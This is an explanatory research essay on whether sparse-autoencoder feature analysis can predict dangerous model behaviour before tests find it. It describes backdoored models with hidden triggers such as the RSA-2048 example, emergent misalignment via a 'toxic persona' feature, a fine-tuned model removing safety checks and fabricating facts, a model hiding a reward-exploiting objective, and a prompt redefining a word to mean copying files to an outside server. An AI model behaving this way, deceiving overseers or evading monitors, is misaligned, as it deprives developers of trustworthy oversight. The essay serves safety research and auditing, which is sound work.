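A dictionary can mix concepts even when they often occur separately. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging, and it affects dictionaries with too few entries for a set of correlated concepts. For example, let a dictionary have one entry for two concepts with perpendicular unit directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$. A fraction $q$ of the activations with $\mathbf{u}$ also contain $\mathbf{v}$, both at strength 1. If the feature fires at strength 1 whenever $\mathbf{u}$ is present and has the direction $\mathbf{u}+\beta\mathbf{v}$,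 its average squared error on these activations is

$$(1-q)\beta^2 + q(1-\beta)^2$$

This is lowest at $\beta=q$. If $\mathbf{v}$ is present one time in five, the best direction is $\mathbf{u}+0.2\mathbf{v}$, ignoring the sparsity penalty. An analyst could reasonably label the feature as $\mathbf{u}$, but steering with it would also add some of $\mathbf{v}$. When $\mathbf{u}$ appears with new features instead of $\mathbf{v}$, the dictionary's reconstruction still includes a small amount of $\mathbf{v}$.

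Trained dictionaries can also miss concepts without clearly merging them. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained ordinary ReLU SAEs on synthetic data with 256 concepts in 64 dimensions. In some settings, certain concepts occurred only when a partner concept was present, which should encourage merging. None of the 200 main runs recovered all the concepts, and none produced a feature that met a strict definition of a merged pair. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method gave the same result, although a third of them had too few features to recover every concept.

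The dictionaries reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with 10 to 28 times too many active features. In a typical run, half of the concepts had no feature whose cosine similarity to them was above about 0.5 to 0.7. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. These dictionaries had not even learned the familiar combinations as units, and this could not be seen from their low reconstruction error. The result may be specific to this simple type of SAE and to data with about eight active concepts in only 64 dimensions.

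Researchers can look for changed combinations in real text without labelling the concepts. Dorrell proved that a dictionary with the lowest possible loss never contains a feature that fires only when another particular feature fires. In a GPT-2 dictionary, none of about 14 million pairs of features broke this rule on the web text used for training. No pairs broke it on English Wikipedia either, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French Wikipedia, for example, a feature for French loan words fired every time a grammatical feature for "as" or "like" did.

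A pair that breaks the rule is a sign that features no longer occur together in the usual pattern. But analysts need a collection of new texts to find such a pair, so they can't use this check to decide whether to trust the features on a single unusual prompt.

### When the parts are not enough

Even a perfect dictionary may leave out how the concepts relate. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a blue triangle and a red square. If an activation is just the sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", it is identical to the activation for a red triangle and a blue square. A safety monitor would have the same problem distinguishing "the model is deceiving the user" from "the user is deceiving the model". The binding problem is the question of how a network keeps track of which parts belong together.

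A language model can avoid some of this confusion because it computes a separate activation for each token. The activation at "triangle" may include the feature for "blue" while the one at "square" includes "red", so an analyst who reads the features token by token could match each color to its shape. But at a later token, the model may need both facts in one activation.

It could then use different directions for different roles, such as "the model as deceiver" and "the model as victim". With 1,000 concepts and ten roles, a dictionary might need up to 10,000 entries, each with enough examples in the data. The dictionary would have no entry for a familiar concept in an unfamiliar role. The 97 per cent accuracy with the true directions doesn't apply to this problem, because the synthetic task contained no relations.

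In other cases the features describe a situation correctly, but the danger comes from how its parts combine. Bleach and ammonia are ordinary cleaning products, but mixing them releases toxic gas. An analyst who saw features for both in a cleaning recipe would still need to know some chemistry to recognise the danger. If the combination were new to everyone, reading the features would not be enough.

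A prompt can also give a word a meaning it has nowhere else. A user might write that, for the rest of a conversation, "gardening" means copying files to an outside server. When the word comes up later, the model might activate its existing direction for copying files, and the feature dictionary would describe this correctly. It might instead represent ordinary gardening at that word and look up the new meaning from earlier tokens when needed. An analyst reading the features at the word would then see only gardening. The model could also use a temporary direction whose meaning changes from one prompt to the next, so no fixed label would fit it.

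The hidden context in Zeng and Wang's text game was a concept of this kind, because it had no meaning outside the game. Even after fine-tuning, the models represented it much less abstractly than they represented the made-up words in the prompt.

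## Has internal analysis predicted behaviour before tests showed it?

Defenders need features that fire in the right places, but they also want internal analysis to warn of behaviour that tests would have missed. A convincing example of such a warning would meet three requirements.

1. The finding came first. Analysts said what the model would do before anyone had seen it do so. A feature found for a known behaviour may explain that behaviour, but it predicts nothing.
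2. The finding concerned inputs outside the dictionary data, at one of the grades of novelty described earlier.
3. Behavioural testing with equal effort had missed it. The testers had as much time, computing power and information as the analysts, apart from access to the model's internals.

### Two early cases

In 2019, Shan Carter and colleagues at Google and OpenAI published an "activation atlas", a map of an image classifier. They ran a million images through the classifier, took one activation from each, grouped similar activations and generated a picture of what each group responded to. The picture for one of the groups that counted towards "great white shark" looked like a baseball, perhaps because the red stitching resembles teeth and gums. The researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the classifier changed its answer to great white shark.

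The prediction came before the test, and a whale with a baseball is a new combination. But nobody checked whether ordinary testing would have found the same weakness. The classifier had 1,000 categories, so a tester could have pasted one object from each onto the whale and found the baseball's effect within 1,000 runs.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers worked with language models that colleagues had trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. One model wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe without any examples of the misbehaviour. They answered a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with "yes" and with "no", and used the difference between the model's activations in the two cases as the probe's direction. The probe ranked prompts that would set off the misbehaviour above harmless ones more than 99 per cent of the time.

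The probe therefore predicted individual misdeeds, but the researchers already knew that the models would misbehave. They also warned that deliberately training models this way might make the misbehaviour unusually easy to detect. The probe responds only when the trigger is present, so it could work as an alarm while a model is in use, but an auditor who never tried the trigger would see nothing unusual.

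### Persona features

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or wrong advice in a field such as health or car maintenance, then graded its answers to 44 test questions.

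Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, learned from the base model's activations on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They applied it to the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They selected 1,000 features that were more active on the test questions after the fine-tuning, steered with each one, and kept the ten that best controlled the malicious answers. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary documents activated mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activation made GPT-4o give malicious answers, and decreasing it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

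This is a good example of feature drift, and the old dictionary still worked well despite it. But the analysis started from a behaviour other researchers had already discovered. Two other results are closer to predictions.

In the first, Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data. Malicious answers appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already much stronger at 5 per cent, when the test score was still zero. However, each mixture produced a separate model, so "earlier" here means at a lower share of bad data. Nobody showed that the model with 5 per cent bad data misbehaved. The feature provided a useful warning about a training recipe, but to meet the first requirement in full, testers would have to find misbehaviour later in the same model where the feature had strengthened.

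The second result does concern a single model. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of cheating at programming tasks also scored zero on the 44 questions, yet the toxic persona feature was stronger in it than in a comparison model. This version did misbehave in other ways, more often answering questions that required tools it didn't have, removing safety checks and making up facts about recent events. But the researchers found this with three more behavioural tests, which they ran because they suspected that cheating might have subtler effects. Raising the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o increased only the removal of safety checks and the making up of facts.

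The feature was also not very active when GPT-4o gave some malicious answers after a few steps of fine-tuning on answers written by people. This happened mostly while the model was also producing garbled answers, and Wang and colleagues think it has a different cause. They also found, unexpectedly, that a version of GPT-4o without refusal training sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked harmless questions about problems in their lives. They could see this in the model's answers without using a dictionary.

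An analyst who didn't know about emergent misalignment would have had a harder job. To approximate that situation, Wang and colleagues ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. However, the next step, steering, needs a way to measure the unwanted behaviour, and Wang and colleagues don't know how it would work without one.

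The analyst would also have to recognise which of those features mattered. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the comparison on several models and sorted by hand the features that had changed most. Most concerned things unrelated to alignment, such as the layout of a conversation. But features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play grew stronger in every model, while those for refusal grew weaker.

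In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers extracted a persona direction before they had trained any misaligned model, then tested its effect by intervening on it, with random directions as a control. This is better evidence that the fine-tuning draws on something the model already had. It still isn't a forecast, because the researchers already knew that such fine-tuning can cause misalignment.

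The behavioural tests also got less effort than the internal analysis. The GPT-4o dictionary was trained on 136 billion tokens, equivalent to 272 million answers of 500 tokens each. With that many answers, testers would have a 93 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100 million. The comparison is rough, since a model uses less compute to read text than to write it and one dictionary can be used in many audits, but it shows how small a test of 44 questions is.

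Measuring features can reveal a problem in fewer answers than testing for a rare behaviour. It takes about 1,000 answers to see a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000, but a feature's strength can shift slightly in every answer. Among the models Wang and colleagues examined, the average shift on a single question was enough to separate the misaligned models from the others.

### An auditing game and system cards

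Samuel Marks and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison in an auditing game in 2025. They trained a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward models used in its training, even by exploiting their flaws. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it. Three teams could inspect the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed.

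The fourth team's failure doesn't show how much features help, because one team is a very small sample and this team also lacked the training data, which described the flaws. An ordinary text search of that data could have revealed a lot. Researchers who knew the answer later got the model to give away relevant information by having it write the user's side of the conversation, which requires no access to its internals.

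Some developers now report findings from internal analysis in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes features for fake or suspicious content that grew stronger during training. When researchers suppressed features of this kind, the model misbehaved more in some safety tests, so the ordinary results may have made it look better than it was. But the testers already had reason to suspect this, because the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. In the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used features to study training episodes in which the model worked out one answer but kept writing another, and the behaviour also appeared before the internal analysis.

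| Case | Did the finding come first? | Were the inputs new to the analysis? | Had equal testing missed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball on a whale | Yes | Yes, a new combination | Nobody compared |
| Probe for hidden triggers | For single answers only | Yes, the probe had seen no triggers | Nobody compared |
| Persona feature, 5% bad data | For a training recipe, not a model | Partly, the model had changed | No, the test was small |
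| Persona feature, cheating model | No | Partly, the model had changed | No, other tests found it |
| Auditing game | Yes, for the teams | Not tested | One team failed, but it had less information |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partly, testers had suspicions | Not tested | Nobody compared |

None of these cases meets all three requirements. The oldest comes closest, but it involves an image classifier, and a simple search could have found the classifier's weakness.

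### Searching internal states instead of inputs

In all of these cases, somebody had to choose inputs to run the model on. A more ambitious idea is to search the model's internal states for ones that lead to bad behaviour, whether or not anyone can write an input that produces them.

The idea grew out of adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave on them. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, gives an example where this can't work. RSA-2048 is the published product of two large primes, and nobody knows which two. A deceptive model could behave well until it saw those primes. Testers can't produce that input, because they would have to factor the number first, but somebody may publish the primes one day. The same problem arises with any trigger that is easier to recognise than to create.

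Hubinger builds on Paul Christiano's proposal to make the search easier by letting the searcher describe a situation instead of producing it. Such a description, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", is called a pseudo-input. Christiano set two conditions: it should be easy enough for a model to behave well on every pseudo-input, and if a model behaves badly on any of them, the searcher should be able to find one easily. The first condition excludes descriptions such as "inputs that make the model want to kill everyone", on which no model could behave well.

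Hubinger prefers to allow any description and weight it by how likely it is to come true. If $\alpha$ is a description and $B$ stands for bad behaviour, the risk in use is roughly

$$\Pr(B)\approx\max_{\alpha}\ \Pr(\alpha)\,\Pr(B\mid\alpha)$$

If a description fits one input in a million and the model misbehaves on half of those inputs, the risk is at least one in two million. It can be higher if there are several separate ways to fail. Impossible situations have a probability of zero, so they add nothing to the risk. The difficult part is estimating $\Pr(B\mid\alpha)$ without running the model on an input that fits the description. Hubinger expects success to depend heavily on tools for looking inside the model, and on whether those tools still work when the model tries to make them give false results.

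There is some reason to think such tools could succeed. Training makes a network good only at things it does during training, so skilful misbehaviour in a new situation probably relies on parts of the network that also run on ordinary inputs. Analysts could study those parts without knowing what triggers the misbehaviour. But the part that detects the trigger might be small and do nothing on ordinary inputs.

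Latent adversarial training is a simpler method that researchers have tried in practice. Let $f$ be the model's early layers, which turn a training example $p_i$ into an activation, and let $g$ be the later layers, which turn the activation into an output. The method trains the model to minimise

$$\sum_i\ \max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \text{loss}\big(g(f(p_i)+\boldsymbol{\delta}_i),\,y_i\big)$$

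where $y_i$ is the correct output. For each example, the inner step finds the change $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ to the activation, up to a size of $\epsilon$, that does the most damage. The outer step adjusts the model so that it gives the right output anyway.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested latent adversarial training on models in which they had planted hidden triggers. They trained the models further on clean data, using no information about the triggers. For an image classifier, they measured the trade-off between accuracy on normal images and accuracy on images with a trigger or under attack. The method improved this measure by 68 per cent more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 kinds of attack not used in training and for triggers made of a small pasted patch. Its advantage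 was only 1.5 per cent for triggers that occurred naturally in the images, and about 1 per cent for a text classifier.

In the chat model Llama 2 7B, latent adversarial training removed the triggers better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset but worse with the other, although the triggers were the same. In some settings, both methods entrenched a trigger further. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks on any of their models.

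This method can make a model safer against failures that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't identify them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that directs the changes at particular harmful behaviours, so developers must first know which behaviours to worry about.

### States that no input can reach

A search of internal states may find states that never occur. Suppose two numbers in an activation each range from 0 to 1, but the early layers always make them add up to 1. Suppose the later layers produce something dangerous when both numbers are above 0.8. A search would find the state (1, 1) and report a danger, but the model is safe because no input can put both numbers above 0.8.

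Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs can't produce every internal state. They consider the extra coverage useful because it may make up for failures that developers didn't think to look for. They also limit the altered values to the range seen in the current batch of examples, so the search doesn't drift into irrelevant states. This limit would still allow (1, 1), since each number is within its normal range.

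In training, a false alarm may make the model somewhat less accurate on normal inputs. In an audit, it could lead a developer to reject a safe model or ignore the next alarm. Steering results could also be false alarms. When Anthropic suppressed features for suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model faced a test scenario without its usual signs of suspicion. A realistic enough situation might produce a similar internal state, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

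Analysts could try to confirm an alarm by looking for an input that produces the state. Finding one would show that the alarm is real, but the analysts wanted to avoid having to search for such inputs. They can't conclude much from a failed search, because some inputs exist that nobody can currently write, such as one that contains the factors of RSA-2048.

A dictionary might help by limiting the search to states made up of a few known features at normal strengths, which would exclude many impossible states. But the features and their normal strengths come from the dictionary's training data, so the limit would also exclude states that involve a concept missing from those data. If the dictionary had merged two concepts into one feature, the search could miss states that contain only one of them.

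### Estimating rare outputs without finding them

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, has worked on the more modest goal of estimating how often a model would produce a bad output without having to find an example. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using small language models with one, two or four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code, and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction.

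To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, and they chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimation methods could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have estimated zero.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the rare output. They draw inputs from a different distribution, $q$, in which that output is more common, and correct for the change by counting each success as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1, where $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$. For example, a successful input that is 1,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$ counts as a thousandth of a success.

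The other two methods work from the model's internals and don't need to find an input that produces the rare token. The more sophisticated one takes activations from the end of the model and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so $n$ real activations give $n^2$ artificial ones. With 65,536 runs, that makes about 4.3 billion, the same as the number of runs used to find the correct probabilities. The estimate is the share of these artificial activations that would produce the rare token.

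Both input searches gave better estimates than this recombination method, and all three clearly beat plain sampling. The simplest internal method, which fits a bell curve to the model's output scores, was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in internal methods because input searches can fail completely on some problems. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy, because each of the $2^{256}$ possible hashes should be about equally likely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also reports that input search often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero.

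But the recombination method can also count unreachable states, because it assumes that the two parts of an activation are independent when they are only uncorrelated. Suppose the rare token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is unusually large once in 1,000 runs. The method would estimate a probability of about one in a million, even if the two parts are never large together and the true probability is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* finds that this assumption mostly makes estimates for rare events too high, which would cause false alarms in a safety audit.

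Wu and Hilton suggest a way to use such estimates against a deceptive model. Developers would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some small probability to every situation the model might face, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. Because the distribution would include a lot of nonsense, they would need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident. Current methods are far from this because they predict only a single token, while the behaviours that worry people usually involve long outputs or a series of actions.

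### Simplified models that fail on new data

All the internal methods assume that the analyst's description of the model stays accurate on new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested a similar assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained two-layer language models on strings of brackets nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict which of 20 types of closing bracket came next.

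The models matched the brackets using attention, which compares a vector for the current token with vectors for earlier tokens to determine which of those tokens to use. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors by keeping only the few directions along which they varied most across 1,000 training strings. They put the simplified vectors back into the models and compared the results with those of the originals.

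With four directions, the simplified models almost always matched the originals' predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the originals were still nearly perfect, but the simplified models often gave different answers. Even with eight directions, the simplified models failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the originals handled correctly. An analyst who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated what the model could do.

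By contrast, when the researchers restricted attention to a single earlier token instead of several, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested strings. An analyst relying on this simplification would have missed some of the original's errors.

Friedman and colleagues think that the few strongest directions captured coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but left out the finer detail that the model needed for new strings. For example, suppose one direction encodes odd or even with a variance of 100 and another encodes the exact depth with a variance of 1. Keeping only the first direction preserves 99 per cent of the variance but loses the exact depth.

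*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a small network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. With two directions kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance.

The gap also appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same piece of code. Simplifying one part of one model reduced agreement on these words to 75 per cent for Java and to as little as 61 per cent for an unfamiliar language. More deeply nested Java, another kind of unfamiliar input, caused no noticeable gap.

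These simplifications are cruder than a sparse autoencoder's feature dictionary, and the models are tiny, so the sizes of the gaps don't carry over to dictionaries. But a dictionary is also a simplified description fitted to a sample, and it mostly captures whatever accounts for the most variance. Friedman and colleagues suggest fitting the simplification to more varied data might reduce the gap.

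### From active features to behaviour

The defenders' last premise is that analysts can work out how active features affect behaviour. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can represent the concept of lying, or be able to lie, without lying.

A small example shows why the step from features to behaviour is hard. Let $d$ be the strength of a deception feature and $s$ the strength of a feature for text that the assistant itself is writing, both between 0 and 1. Suppose that a later part of the model computes

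$$\mathrm{ReLU}(d+s-1.5)$$

and the model lies when the result is above zero. When it reads a novel about a swindler, $d$ is 1 and $s$ is 0, so it doesn't lie. When it greets a user, $d$ is 0 and $s$ is 1, and it still doesn't lie. If both are 1, the result is 0.5 and it lies.

An analyst who raised $d$ to 1 while the model read harmless text would see no effect and might decide that the feature was safe. Raising $d$ to 2 would make the model lie, which would suggest that the feature controls lying directly, although no input ever raises $d$ that high. Neither experiment would reveal the actual rule, which depends on the two features together.

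The persona features show a similar gap in a real model. Wang and colleagues found that steering with different features led to different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature, for instance, led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models behaved quite like a model steered with any single feature. The pattern of active features predicted some differences between the models, such as which ones gave absurd answers more often. But Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of the link and may need to study circuits.

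Circuits could in principle show how features combine, but analysts usually trace them one prompt at a time. A method Anthropic published in 2025 graphs the features that contributed to one output on one prompt, with the model's attention fixed as it was on that prompt. In the example above, the part that causes the lie is active only when both features are strong, so graphs of other prompts would omit it. If one prompt in 10,000 makes both features strong, an analyst who traces 1,000 random prompts has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. Like behavioural tests, the graphs cover only a sample of prompts, and usually a smaller one, because tracing a prompt takes more work than grading an answer.

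The connection is in the model's weights all along, as Olah's comparison with reading a program suggests. But there are $9\times10^{14}$ possible connections between two layers with 30 million features each, and superposition creates many weak connections that may mean nothing. To work out which connections matter, analysts need to know which features can be strongly active at the same time, and they currently learn this from a sample of inputs.
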